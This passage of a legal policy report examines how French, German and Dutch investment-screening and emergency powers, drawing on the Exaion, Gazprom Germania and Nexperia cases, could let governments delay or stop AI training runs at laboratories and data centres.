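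French conditions are also harder to make effective when the foreign investor has only a minority stake, because they bind the investor, and only the investor faces penalties for breaking them. An investor that owns 80 percent of a laboratory can usually make it comply, but one that owns 15 percent can only vote and try to persuade. Italian decrees, by contrast, can bind the target company itself.

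The minister must refuse the investment if attaching conditions would not be enough to protect national interests. The minister may also refuse it because of the investor's record, such as a recent conviction for certain crimes or a penalty for an earlier unauthorised investment. If the minister does not answer in time, the application counts as rejected.

### Exaion and Velan

The French case closest to AI development is the sale of Exaion. Exaion, founded by the state-owned electricity company EDF, runs data centres for high-performance computing and offers secure cloud and AI infrastructure. On 11 August 2025 the American Bitcoin miner MARA agreed to buy 64 percent of Exaion, partly to expand its AI computing business (EDF (2025)).

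The French government examined MARA's $168 million deal to buy a stake in Exaion, EDF's data center unit, for risks to national sovereignty and asked for a deeper review. It approved the sale on condition that a French investor take a stake, and MARA completed the purchase in February 2026 (Bloomberg's *France Clears Sale of EDF Data Center Unit to Bitcoin Miner MARA* (2026)). NJJ Capital, the investment firm of the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, agreed to take 10 percent of Mara France, MARA's vehicle for the purchase, equivalent to about 6.4 percent of Exaion.

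MARA owns most of Exaion but does not appoint most of its board. According to EDF, MARA and EDF's venture capital arm each appoint three directors and NJJ appoints one, and Exaion's chief executive also has a seat. EDF remains a shareholder and a customer.

This arrangement affects who makes decisions at Exaion but does not restrict what its machines compute, so it would not prevent Exaion from renting them to a laboratory for a training run. The ministry may have set other conditions that are not public, because it normally keeps conditions confidential to protect defence and business secrets. If MARA broke a condition, the minister could use the powers described below at Exaion, which supplies compute for AI.

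The law would not cover many data centre companies. Gide reports that the Treasury normally excludes those that only rent out space for customers' own machines. According to McDermott, such a company can still be covered if its customers are particularly sensitive.

A refusal can end the takeover of a foreign group that has French subsidiaries. In October 2023 the minister refused to let the American company Flowserve acquire two French subsidiaries of the Canadian valve maker Velan. One of them, Segault, made valves for French nuclear submarines. Flowserve then abandoned its purchase of the whole Velan group. If an American laboratory wanted to buy a foreign competitor with a research office in Paris, a French refusal could also end that takeover, but both laboratories could keep training models separately.

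### Orders after a breach

Article L151-3-1 of the Code gives the minister further powers after an investor has broken the rules. For comparison, the table also includes the power to refuse an application.

| Order | What must have happened | Danger the minister must show |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the investment | An investor has applied for authorisation | Conditions would not protect national interests; a refusal based on the investor's record is also possible |
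| Order the investor to apply, to restore the earlier situation at its own expense, or to change the investment | The investor made the investment without authorisation | None beyond the breach |
| Withdraw the authorisation, order the investor to comply, or impose substitute duties | The minister considers that the investor broke its conditions | None beyond the breach |
| Take interim measures | Either kind of breach | National interests are compromised or likely to be |

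If an investor breaches its obligations, the minister can impose substitute duties, which can include selling the sensitive activity. Before issuing any order after a breach, the minister must normally let the investor respond, except in an emergency. The investor can challenge the order in court.

The interim measures could affect an AI laboratory most directly. If national interests are compromised or likely to be, the minister can:

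- suspend the voting rights of the shares for which the investor needed authorisation
- prohibit or limit dividends on those shares
- temporarily suspend, restrict or prohibit the "free disposal" (*libre disposition*) of assets linked to the sensitive activity
- appoint a representative (*mandataire*) to protect national interests inside the company

The representative can block any decision of the company's governing bodies that is likely to harm national interests. The company pays the representative, and the minister sets the fee. The English version in French Business Law's *Article L151-3-1 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* wrongly adds that the representative protects the investors' interests. The French text mentions only national interests.

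These powers do not expire after a fixed time, although the minister must impose any penalty within a reasonable period. An American fund that bought 15 percent of a sensitive AI company in September 2026 without noticing the new threshold could therefore receive an order years later. The fund could ask to correct the mistake by filing late, which would make the purchase valid but would not protect the fund from a fine.

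### How conditions can change later

The investor and the minister can both start a revision of the conditions, but the minister has fewer grounds for doing so.

| Reason for revising the conditions | The investor can ask | The minister can start a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Economic or regulatory circumstances changed in a way nobody could foresee at the time of the deal | Yes | No |
| The company's shareholders changed, or the investor's own chain of owners did | Yes | Yes |
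| One of the original conditions provides for a revision | Yes | Yes |

The minister could not revise the conditions of an American fund's investment solely because a laboratory had discovered a much more powerful training method, since such a discovery is not on the list of reasons for revising them.

However, AI laboratories often raise money, and each new shareholder gives the minister a chance to change the conditions. Read literally, Article R151-9 does not require the new shareholder to be foreign or to buy a large stake. If a French pension fund bought 3 percent of the laboratory, the minister could propose new conditions for the American fund, after giving it 45 working days to comment. The new conditions would still have to be proportionate, and a court could object to strict new limits on training if the change in shareholders itself created little risk.

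A clause in the original conditions would be more reliable. It could let the minister revise them whenever the laboratory planned a training run above, say, 10²⁶ operations, even if the laboratory made those plans after the approval. The clause would have to be included from the start, though, and any stricter condition would still have to address a risk connected with the investment.

The laboratory's owners can also end the minister's control. According to McDermott, an authorisation expires if the investor's chain of owners becomes entirely French, because the law then has no foreign investor to regulate. The conditions would presumably end too, so the shareholders of a Paris laboratory could avoid a limit on training by having a French investor buy the American fund's shares.

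### Could the representative stop a training run?

Suppose an American fund owns 30 percent of a Paris laboratory that supplies the French army. The minister approved the investment on condition that the fund have no access to the laboratory's model weights and that the weights stay in France. Officials then discover that the fund has copied the weights to a server in Virginia. The laboratory's board is due to vote next week on spending €300 million to train a more capable model.

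The minister can appoint a representative because the fund has broken its conditions and a foreign copy of a model the army uses plausibly endangers national defence. If the new model would be more useful to an adversary than the old one, and the fund might obtain its weights in the same way, the representative has a strong reason to block the board's decision until the laboratory has secured its systems.

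It is less clear whether the representative could block the run because the model itself would be dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons. Article L151-3-1 supports a broad reading, since it covers "any decision" that could harm national interests and does not expressly require the harm to come from the investor or the earlier breach. Once the representative is in place, a danger to public security might therefore be enough, even if the fund had nothing to do with it.

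The laboratory would answer that the measure is interim and meant to protect national interests while the minister deals with a bad investment. If the fund deleted its copy and lost all access, a representative would no longer be needed, and the minister could hardly keep one there to supervise the laboratory's research. The law also allows only measures that appear necessary, so a court would probably accept a delay connected with the breach more readily than an open-ended ban on training.

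If the board had approved the run in January and the representative arrived in June, there might be no new decision to block. The term for governing bodies, *organes sociaux*, normally covers the shareholders' meeting, the board and the chief executive, but not a head of research who launches a computation within an approved budget. The representative could block a later decision to rent more machines if it reached the board or the chief executive, but the law does not explicitly authorize the representative to give orders to engineers.

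The minister might try to stop a training run already under way by using the power over assets. The laboratory's processors and weights are clearly linked to its sensitive activity. If "free disposal" of these assets includes using them, the minister could temporarily prohibit the laboratory from running the processors, which would stop the run directly. Everyday French supports this reading, since a person who has the *libre disposition* of a machine can use it freely.

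But the French Civil Code defines ownership as the right to enjoy things and to dispose of them, which suggests that using a machine is different from disposing of it. On this narrower reading, the minister could stop the laboratory from selling, transferring or pledging its processors, but not from using them. That would fit the measure's likely purpose of keeping an investor from emptying the company while the minister investigates. The narrower reading seems more likely for a cluster of processors, though a court might be more flexible in an emergency. Even under that reading, the minister could prevent the laboratory from selling or licensing its model weights.

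The other orders would do less to stop the run. Suspending the fund's voting rights would leave the holders of the other 70 percent of the shares in charge, and they may want the run as much as the fund did. Ordering the fund to sell its shares to another investor would not take money from the laboratory. If the fund had bought newly issued shares and the minister ordered it to undo that purchase, the laboratory might have to return the money, which could stop the run if the laboratory had no other financing.

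The minister might instead impose a substitute duty that serves the same purpose as the one the fund broke, such as preventing any new training until the weights are secure. A fund with 30 percent of the votes cannot promise to prevent training, however, so this would work better if the fund controlled the laboratory.

### Laboratories without a foreign investor

If French founders and French funds own all of a laboratory, no foreign investor can have broken the rules by investing in it. The minister therefore cannot appoint a representative under Article L151-3-1, even if the laboratory's next model might be very dangerous.

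The same limit applies to a laboratory whose foreign investors have followed the rules. An American fund might own 30 percent, have the minister's approval and comply with every condition. If the laboratory then plans a training run that alarms the government, the danger to public security does not by itself allow interim measures. The minister would have to wait for a breach or for a chance to revise the conditions. However, the minister could appoint a representative at another laboratory doing the same work if its investor had kept a forbidden copy of some weights.

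France also has a modern golden share, the *action spécifique*, which does not depend on a foreign investment. According to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the 2019 PACTE law extended it beyond privatisations. It is limited to companies in a sensitive activity that, on 1 January 2018, either belonged to the state's shareholding portfolio or were listed and at least 5 percent owned by the public investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral cannot qualify because it was founded in 2023.

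## Germany's acquisition review and its power to issue individual orders

German foreign trade law lets the economics ministry review an investor's purchase of a German company or of a large enough stake in one. Section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act (*Außenwirtschaftsgesetz*) also lets the ministry restrict a single transaction or act in foreign trade, even if nobody is buying a company. In April 2022 the ministry used section 6 to put the gas company Gazprom Germania under the control of a federal agency. A similar order could probably stop a laboratory from sending model weights abroad or a data centre from training a model for a foreign customer, but it probably could not stop a German laboratory from training a model on its own machines in Germany.

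### Acquisition review

Sections 55 to 62 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance (*Außenwirtschaftsverordnung*) set out a cross-sector review, which can cover any German company, and a stricter review for defence companies.

| | Cross-sector review | Defence review |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | From outside the EU and the four countries that Germany treats like EU states | All foreign buyers |
| Companies | Any German company; buyers must notify the ministry if the company is on the list in section 55a | Makers and developers of military equipment, or of IT security products for classified state information |
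| Smallest stake | 25 percent of votes; 20 percent for listed technologies such as AI; 10 percent for critical infrastructure | 10 percent of votes |
| Ground for intervening | The purchase is likely to impair public order or security in Germany or another EU state, or certain EU projects | Germany's essential security interests |
| Who must agree to a prohibition | The whole federal government | The foreign, interior and defence ministries |

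The defence review also covers companies that used to make military equipment and still have the knowledge to do so. A laboratory that once wrote targeting software for the army might therefore remain covered years after it switched to civilian models.

The 10 percent threshold matters for compute because it applies to critical infrastructure, which includes IT facilities whose failure would cause serious shortages or endanger public safety, according to *Treuhandanordnung bei der Investitionsprüfung* (2022), a paper by the German parliament's research service. An American investor might need clearance to buy 10 percent of a large data centre company, but could buy the same share of an ordinary AI laboratory without it. The ministry may also review a purchase by an EU company if there are signs that the parties structured it to avoid review.

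When an investor holds a stake indirectly, the ministry looks at the percentage held at each level of the chain and does not multiply the percentages, as A&O Shearman's *Germany to consolidate FDI screening rules* (2026) explains. If an American fund owns 20 percent of a Luxembourg holding company that owns 20 percent of a German laboratory, the fund may therefore have to notify the ministry, even though its economic share of the laboratory is only 4 percent.

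When a buyer must notify the ministry of a deal, the steps that carry out the purchase remain provisionally invalid until the ministry clears it or the deadline for prohibiting it passes. Until then, the buyer may not use its new votes, and any resolution it passes with them is void. The seller also may not give the buyer information about the sensitive parts of the company. For an AI laboratory, that would probably include its model weights and training methods. These rules delay the buyer's influence, but the existing managers can keep training models throughout the review.

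The ministry can then clear the deal, clear it with binding orders or prohibit it. It must consider orders before prohibiting a deal, and it can address them to the parties and their affiliated companies. Sometimes it negotiates a contract with the parties instead of issuing orders. An order could require a buyer to keep a laboratory's model weights in Germany. A cap on training would be harder to justify because, as in Italy and France, the danger has to come from the purchase.

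If the parties have already completed a prohibited purchase, the ministry can restrict the buyer's voting rights or appoint a trustee to reverse the deal at the buyer's expense. The government modelled this trustee on one in German competition law, whom legal writers compare to an insolvency administrator. Some of them think the ministry must define the trustee's powers in each case. The trustee's task is to return the company to its previous owners, which would not normally involve deciding which AI models its engineers may train.

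In November 2022, the German government prohibited the German company Elmos from selling its chip factory in Dortmund to Silex, a Swedish company. Because Silex had a Chinese parent, being based in the EU did not protect the deal. The factory continued to make chips, and in 2023 Elmos agreed to sell it to the American company Littelfuse.

Prohibitions have become more common in recent years, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), although the ministry has been willing to discuss remedies in sensitive cases.

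### What section 6 allows

Under section 6, the ministry can restrict "legal transactions and actions" in foreign trade, or require someone to act, in order to avert a danger in an individual case. The danger must threaten one of the interests in section 4. In the English translation in RespectUs' *Aussenwirtschaftsgesetz (AWG) v. 6. Juni 2013*, which shows the Act as of February 2024, these are:

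- Germany's essential security interests
- the peaceful coexistence of nations
- Germany's foreign relations, if the disturbance would be substantial
- public order or security in Germany or another EU state, including the security of certain EU projects
- the supply of vital needs in Germany, to protect people's health and lives

Section 5 lists typical subjects of restrictions, such as weapons, goods used to develop weapons, and purchases of companies. AI models are not among them, but the section introduces its examples with "particularly", so the ministry can restrict other things. Restrictions meant to secure the supply of vital needs require an actual and sufficiently serious danger to a fundamental interest of society.

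The ministry can issue a section 6 order faster than it can prohibit an acquisition. It needs the agreement of the foreign and finance ministries but not of the whole government, and in an emergency it only has to consult those two ministries. If the order restricts movements of capital or payments, the ministry must also consult the central bank. The order can take effect as soon as the ministry publishes it in the Federal Gazette, and a lawsuit does not automatically suspend it.

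The order expires after six months unless the government puts the restriction into an ordinance, a general rule that it can issue without a new law. The government does not need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, but it must revoke the ordinance if the Bundestag demands this within four months. The ministry can set a period other than six months for orders that restrict someone's money and economic resources, or stop others from providing them.

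Section 4 also requires the ministry to interfere as little as possible with economic freedom and to lift a restriction once the reasons for it no longer apply. The ministry may interfere with existing contracts only if the protected interest is in serious jeopardy.

Germany introduced the power to issue individual orders in 1992 because ordinances were too slow for cases such as an export about to leave the country. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, legal commentators regard these orders as exceptional. Until 2022, they were not a usual way to take over a company's management.

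### The Gazprom Germania order

Gazprom Germania was the holding company for much of the Russian gas group Gazprom's business in Germany and neighbouring countries. Its subsidiaries traded and transported gas and ran storage facilities. Gazprom Export was its only shareholder until 25 March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

On that day Gazprom Export transferred all the shares in Gazprom Germania to another Russian company, Gazprom export business services (GPEBS). On 31 March a company called Palmary received 0.1 percent of GPEBS. GPEBS itself held the other 99.9 percent, but a company cannot vote with shares in itself, so Palmary controlled every vote in GPEBS and therefore in Gazprom Germania. The German ministry did not know who was behind Palmary. On 1 April GPEBS resolved to liquidate Gazprom Germania and told its managers to do so, as the law firm Raue recounts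 in *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?* (2022).

The ministry intervened on 4 April with an order based on section 6. Gazprom Germania operated critical infrastructure, so Palmary should have notified the ministry of the purchase. It had not, and the purchase was provisionally invalid as a result. Palmary was also not allowed to vote, so the resolution to liquidate the company was a second breach. The ministry argued that the two breaches together endangered its review of the purchase, and therefore public order and security.

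The order appointed the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecoms networks, as trustee until 30 September 2022. According to BMWK (2022), the economics ministry's own announcement, it had these effects:

- The shareholders could no longer vote.
- Their votes passed to the Bundesnetzagentur.
- The Bundesnetzagentur could dismiss managers, appoint new ones and give them instructions.
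- The company needed the Bundesnetzagentur's approval to manage or dispose of its assets.

Raue concluded that the trustee had all the powers of a sole shareholder, including changing the articles of association and buying or selling stakes in other companies. The owner kept the right to profits. Contracts with customers continued, and neither the German state nor the regulator became a party to them.

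The trustee soon became involved in daily business. On 8 April the Bundesnetzagentur decided to appoint Egbert Laege, a former board member of the European Energy Exchange, as an administrator with full power of attorney alongside the existing managers (Bundesnetzagentur 2022). Gazprom Germania's subsidiary WINGAS told business partners that the Bundesnetzagentur was preventing an uncontrolled outflow of money and allowing only the payments needed to keep the business running. On 3 June Laege became chief executive, replacing Igor Fedorov, who stepped down by agreement, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2022).

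The section 6 order lasted 74 days. On 17 June the ministry replaced it with an order under the Energy Security Act, the law it also used for later energy trusteeships, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary for Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE)* records. The trusteeship ended on 15 December 2022.

### The dispute over the legal basis

Lawyers questioned the order within days. Section 15 of the Act allowed the government to provide by ordinance for a trustee to hold a buyer's votes during a review, but the government had not issued such an ordinance. In *Eine “treue Hand” für schwere Zeiten*, Christian Tietje (2022) argued that the ministry could not use an individual order instead. He found the intervention politically and economically convincing, but legally questionable.

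Tietje mainly argued that courts should read section 6 narrowly, because foreign trade is free in principle and the section is an exception. If another part of the Act already forbids something, the ministry should not use section 6 to add further restrictions. The buyer was already barred from voting, and the Act provided another way to appoint a trustee. The choice of legal basis mattered because a trusteeship seriously interferes with property and the freedom to run a business, and ordinances have to meet special constitutional requirements.

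The Wissenschaftliche Dienste found the wording less clear. Section 6 does not mention trustees, which supports Tietje. But it lists its measures only as examples, and when the government proposed the power, it described individual orders as an independent option alongside ordinances. An order also suits a danger at a single company better than a general rule does. This is a reasonable defence of the order, though it would be weaker if the ministry had months to prepare and still avoided issuing an ordinance.

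The Act has since gained new sections, up to section 6g in lexmea's *Außenwirtschaftsgesetz*. They appear to include a trusteeship rule that a parliamentary committee added to a sanctions bill. The Deutscher Bundestag describes the rule as applying to European subsidiaries of Russian parent companies. Its wording closely follows the Gazprom Germania order. A federal body can take over the shareholders' votes, replace and instruct the managers, and require the company to get its consent before disposing of assets. The rule concerns shareholders under sanctions, so it would not affect a laboratory whose American or German owners are not under sanctions.

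### A trustee at an AI laboratory

A trustee with the powers that the Bundesnetzagentur had at Gazprom Germania could order the managers to end a training run, replace them if they refused, and withhold approval for spending on electricity or rented machines. The representative whom the French minister can appoint can only block decisions, but because the German trustee could give orders, it could stop a run even if the board had approved it months earlier.

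The ministry had unusually good grounds for intervening in Gazprom Germania. An unknown foreign buyer had broken the notification rules and was about to dissolve a company on which Germany's gas supply depended. The ministry appointed a trustee to keep the business going. It could use the same legal powers to close down an AI laboratory's main activity, but it would have to justify the order on different grounds.

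The closest AI equivalent would be an unidentified foreign company buying a laboratory without telling the ministry. If the new owner ordered the managers to send the weights to Singapore and double the size of the next training run, the ministry could issue an order like the one from 2022. A trustee could block the transfer and delay the run until officials knew who the owner was, since a more capable model would be more valuable to a hostile buyer. Once the ministry had prohibited the purchase and the old owners had their shares back, this reason for the delay would no longer apply.

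If the owners had bought their shares lawfully, the ministry could not rely on a defective purchase to justify appointing a trustee. It would have to show that the laboratory's own conduct in foreign trade endangered one of the interests in section 4, and that no milder measure would be enough. For most dangers, an order prohibiting a particular export would be milder.

### Which AI activities count as foreign trade

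Section 6 requires a cross-border element because it applies only to foreign trade and payments. Section 1 defines these as trade in goods, services, capital and payments, and other types of trade, with foreign territories. It adds only one kind of dealing between German residents, the trade in foreign valuables and gold. Naming that trade would have been unnecessary if the definition already covered ordinary domestic business.

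| Activity | Cross-border element | Could section 6 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or sending weights to a company in the United States | Export of software or technology | Yes |
| Copying weights to the laboratory's own branch in Switzerland | Export; the Act treats a foreign branch as legally independent | Yes |
| Publishing weights on the internet | People outside the EU can download them | Probably |
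| Renting processors in Germany to a laboratory in the United States | Service for a foreign customer | Yes |
| Receiving money from a foreign parent for a training run | Movement of capital | Yes |
| Buying processors directly from Taiwan | Import of goods | Yes |
| Training on processors the laboratory already owns in Germany | None | Probably not |

Even if the activity counts as foreign trade, the ministry would still have to show a danger and choose a proportionate measure. For dealings with other EU states, it would also have to respect the EU's rules on free movement.

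#### Sending weights abroad

Sending model weights abroad fits the Act well, because an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. The Act does not mention model weights, and a laboratory could argue that a file of numbers is neither software nor technology. This argument would probably not help it much, because section 1 also covers other types of trade with foreign territories.

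An order against sending weights abroad would not prevent the laboratory from training the model or using it in Germany, but it could interrupt a training run spread over several countries. If processors in Munich and Zurich train one model together, they have to exchange updates throughout the run, and those updates contain information about the model. The ministry could prohibit the exchange, and the company would have to finish the run in one place or stop.

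#### Renting compute to a foreign customer

Compute rental is the clearest case in which section 6 could stop a training run in Germany. If an American laboratory rented 10,000 processors in Frankfurt for four months to train a model, the data centre company would be providing a service to a foreign customer. If the ministry ordered the company to suspend that service, the run would stop in Frankfurt. The order could last six months, which is longer than the rental.

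The data centre company could object that it has a binding contract, so the ministry would have to show that German security or another protected interest was in serious jeopardy. A milder measure might be enough, such as requiring the American laboratory to prove that it had secured the model against theft. If the laboratory had a saved copy of the half-trained model outside Germany, it could continue training it there.

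The laboratory could also rent the processors through a German subsidiary, which counts as a German resident even if an American company owns all of it. If the data centre were also German, the rental itself would no longer be foreign trade. The ministry could still try to restrict the parent's funding for the rental, or the transfer of the finished weights to the United States. Restricting the transfer might discourage the parent from starting the run, since it could not take the weights home.

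An order against funding could be more useful than other individual orders because it can last longer than the general six-month limit. Section 6 expressly allows the ministry to stop someone from providing money or economic resources to a particular person or company, and the ministry can choose how long the order lasts. If a laboratory depended on monthly payments from a foreign parent, such an order could stop its training for a year or more. It would have little effect on a laboratory with German investors or a large bank balance.

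#### Training entirely in Germany

A German-owned laboratory in Munich might train a model on its own processors for German customers, with no foreign buyer, lender or supplier involved. The economics ministry might argue that the laboratory will eventually sell access abroad, which would make training the first step of an export. But almost every German manufacturer exports something. If preparing to export were enough, section 6 would apply to most of German industry, and the words "foreign trade" would hardly limit it.

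The government's better argument rests on the Gazprom Germania order of April 2022, which restricted how the company managed all its assets, not only those it wanted to move abroad. The ministry could say that once a case has a cross-border element, it may also control domestic acts connected with it. This argument would apply more strongly to a laboratory whose foreign parent gives instructions for each training run than to the Munich laboratory. But the connection was much closer at Gazprom Germania than it would be even at such a laboratory, because Gazprom Germania's foreign owner had no right to vote and was trying to dissolve the company.

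Section 5's provision on "development and manufacture" applies only to Germans acting abroad, and only to weapons and other military goods. Section 6 adopts the same provision, so the ministry could order a German engineer in Zurich to stop developing AI for a weapon if the work endangered a protected interest. The provision does not cover the same engineer's work in Munich, and a general language model would not normally count as a military good. If the Act already covered all development as part of foreign trade, it would hardly need a special provision for military development by Germans abroad.

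The Munich laboratory may still need something from abroad during a long training run, such as replacement processors or help from a foreign engineer. The ministry could restrict these if they created a danger. As with the Italian control of purchasing plans, such restrictions would not stop a laboratory that already had everything it needed.

### The planned investment screening act

The German government wants to move acquisition review into a separate Investment Screening Act (*Investitionsprüfungsgesetz*). Germany had already anticipated changes to the screening rules in its 2023 China strategy, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *The Evaluation of the German FDI Regime* (2023). A. & O. Shearman notes that the previous government had also accepted the constitutional case for putting such extensive powers in an act of parliament instead of an ordinance.

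On 28 January 2026 the government announced that it would present a draft by the middle of the year. A Bundestag motion demanded one immediately and cited the sale of TanQuid, which its sponsors feared would not be the last sale of important German infrastructure. Around 1 October, economics minister Katherina Reiche was bringing forward a draft meant to protect the economy, particularly from Chinese influence, according to *Wirtschaftsministerium plant schärfere Investitionsprüfungen* (2026).

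Before the draft appeared, A&O Shearman expected several changes that could matter for AI:

- **Licences:** The ministry might review agreements that give a foreign company sensitive know-how without any shares. A company that licensed a laboratory's weights to avoid buying the laboratory could then come under review. Ordinary commercial licences would probably not.
- **New facilities:** The law might cover some greenfield investments in especially sensitive fields, but not all of them.
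- **Nationality:** The ministry would judge individual investors by their nationality instead of where they live. A German investor in San Francisco would no longer count as foreign, while an American in Berlin would.
- **Internal reorganisations:** More transactions inside a corporate group would be exempt. An American laboratory might find it easier to move its German research company from one subsidiary to another.
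- **Small companies:** There would still be no minimum turnover or number of employees, so the ministry could review the sale of a start-up with five researchers.

The licensing change would bring acquisition review closer to section 6, because the ministry could then examine a transfer of technology even if the company's owners stayed the same. The ministry would still need an agreement with a foreign party to review, and the Munich laboratory could avoid making such an agreement until its training run was over.

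## Dutch, Danish and Czech powers that reach ongoing business

In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, gave himself the power to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, although nobody was buying the company. He relied on a 1952 act about keeping goods available in emergencies instead of the Dutch screening law. Danish and Czech screening laws cover more than the purchase of companies. Danish authorities can review certain contracts, and the Czech government can forbid a foreign investor from continuing an existing investment.

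### Why the Dutch screening law did not fit Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes relatively simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese group Wingtech bought it before the Netherlands had a general screening law, the *Wet veiligheidstoets investeringen, fusies en overnames* (Wet Vifo). The law applies when an investor gains control of a sensitive company or significant influence over it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In September 2025 the minister was worried about how Nexperia's chief executive was running the company, but no investor was gaining new rights in it.

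The Wet Vifo had proved too narrow for an earlier deal, Nexperia's purchase of the Dutch start-up Nowi. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked why the government could not investigate the purchase. The ministry answered that it could review older purchases of technology companies only if the companies worked with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

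Taylor Wessing noted in December 2025 that the Dutch government planned to extend the Wet Vifo to some AI technologies. The extension would bring more purchases of AI companies under review, but it would not cover training by a laboratory whose owners stay the same.

### What the Goods Availability Act allows

The Dutch parliament passed the Goods Availability Act (*Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*) to prepare for war. The original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), allows any minister, with the economics minister's agreement, to order whoever owns, holds or uses a good:

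- not to change the good, its condition, its location or the way it is used without permission
- to make specified changes of the same kinds
- not to consume or process the good without permission
- to maintain the good properly

An order also binds later owners, and the minister can require compliance outside the Netherlands. If someone disobeys, the minister can have officials prevent or undo the violation at that person's expense, and that person's staff must help the officials. A deliberate violation can lead to two years in prison. The state must compensate people harmed by an order.

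The current version covers preparation for "emergencies" (*noodsituaties*) instead of war. In reply to questions from the MPs Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, Karremans argued that a serious threat to Dutch economic security can count as an emergency. He added that no specific emergency has to be expected, as long as one is conceivable. On this reading, a minister can act long before there is a shortage.

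### What the minister could block

Karremans issued the order on 30 September 2025. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament dated 14 October, he explained that Nexperia's chief executive appeared to be moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. The ministry's second letter under the same title, sent on 19 November, added that there were plans to close or shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had moved.

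Taylor Wessing describes the order as a one-year freeze on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel. It was the first use of the act since 1952. The minister could stop or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future in Europe or the supply of chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Karremans said the state had not taken over Nexperia and was only its "supervisor" (*toezichthouder*). Unlike the German trustee at Gazprom Germania, he did not acquire the shareholders' votes.

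The order did not restrict normal production. According to the November letter, production in all Nexperia's factories, and all its exports, had to continue. A freeze of this kind would be a poor way to halt AI development, because training new models is an AI laboratory's normal business. A Dutch laboratory under the same order might need permission to send its researchers' work to Singapore, but not to start its next training run.

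The minister had no direct authority over Nexperia's factories in Asia. In Karremans (2025), *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia*, he told parliament that the order worked through the Dutch head office's control of its subsidiaries and depended heavily on the cooperation of Nexperia's management. An order to a Dutch AI company could similarly cover its data centre in Sweden. But if the Dutch company were a subsidiary of an American laboratory, the order would not bind the parent's data centres in Texas.

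Karremans also told parliament that, of all the measures the ministry had examined, only the 1952 act was suitable and proportionate, but he did not list the others. The ministry unit that supervises orders under the act is also responsible for investment screening, according to Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025). The minister therefore had officials who knew the screening law, but he still needed a different law to control the decisions of a company whose owner was not changing.

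### What the Enterprise Chamber did

On 1 October 2025, the day after the order, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes about how companies are run. The court suspended the chief executive the same day and confirmed the suspension a week later. It also appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator's management.

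These measures went further than the minister's order because they changed who ran the company and who voted its shares. The court was concerned about conflicts of interest, self-enrichment, risks to Nexperia's finances and improper attempts to dismiss employees and fellow directors. In February 2026 it ordered a full investigation and kept the measures in place (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). Wingtech regretted that the court had not fully restored its rights as a shareholder, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). If the investigation leads to a finding of mismanagement, the court can dismiss directors and annul company decisions.

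A temporary director with the deciding vote at an AI laboratory could reject the budget for a training run. But the Enterprise Chamber acts in the company's interest, while the minister's order protects the public, and Karremans pointed out that these interests do not have to coincide. A large training run might endanger the public and still be a sound business decision. The court would have a clearer reason to act if the chief executive had hidden the run from the board, or if a failed run could bankrupt the laboratory.

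### The suspension and the dispute in late 2026

China responded on 4 October 2025 with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites, which cut and package chips made from European silicon wafers. Some of Nexperia's customers ran short of chips and had to halt production. On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports.

Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. His reasons were that China was again granting export permits, that the suspension would help the negotiations, that the court's measures were still in force, and that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had led to the order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension "a constructive step". Nexperia still had to tell the minister if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites, and in December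 the government was keeping the order in reserve. The order was to last at most one year, so it would have expired at the end of September 2026 unless the minister renewed it or the suspension paused that period.

The dispute has since moved to the courts. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out or assisting with the Dutch measures, according to Zhang (2026), *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a competing supply chain in China, according to Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. If that is true, the Dutch measures did not stop the head office from losing control of part of the business.

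On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber imposed further interim measures at Nexperia's request. Wingtech must, among other things, withdraw some of its claims in China, and faces penalties of up to €300 million if it does not comply. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials will now ask investors whether they want a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). If they find a buyer, the Wet Vifo may apply after all, because an investor would be gaining control or influence.

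### Whether the 1952 act could stop a training run

The Goods Availability Act covers the way any good is used (*de wijze waarop het wordt gebruikt*). This is broader than the Italian rule on changes of intended use, because the act requires no company resolution and the owner can be Dutch. The minister can order a change of use as well as forbid one. Read literally, the act would let the minister order a purely Dutch laboratory to stop using its processors for training.

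The main obstacle is the act's purpose, since the order must be necessary to keep goods available. In a case like that of the Milan data centre, the minister could forbid the owner to take servers that hospitals need and use them for AI training. The minister could perhaps also reserve a laboratory's cluster for public services to prepare for an emergency, and this would interrupt any training run on it.

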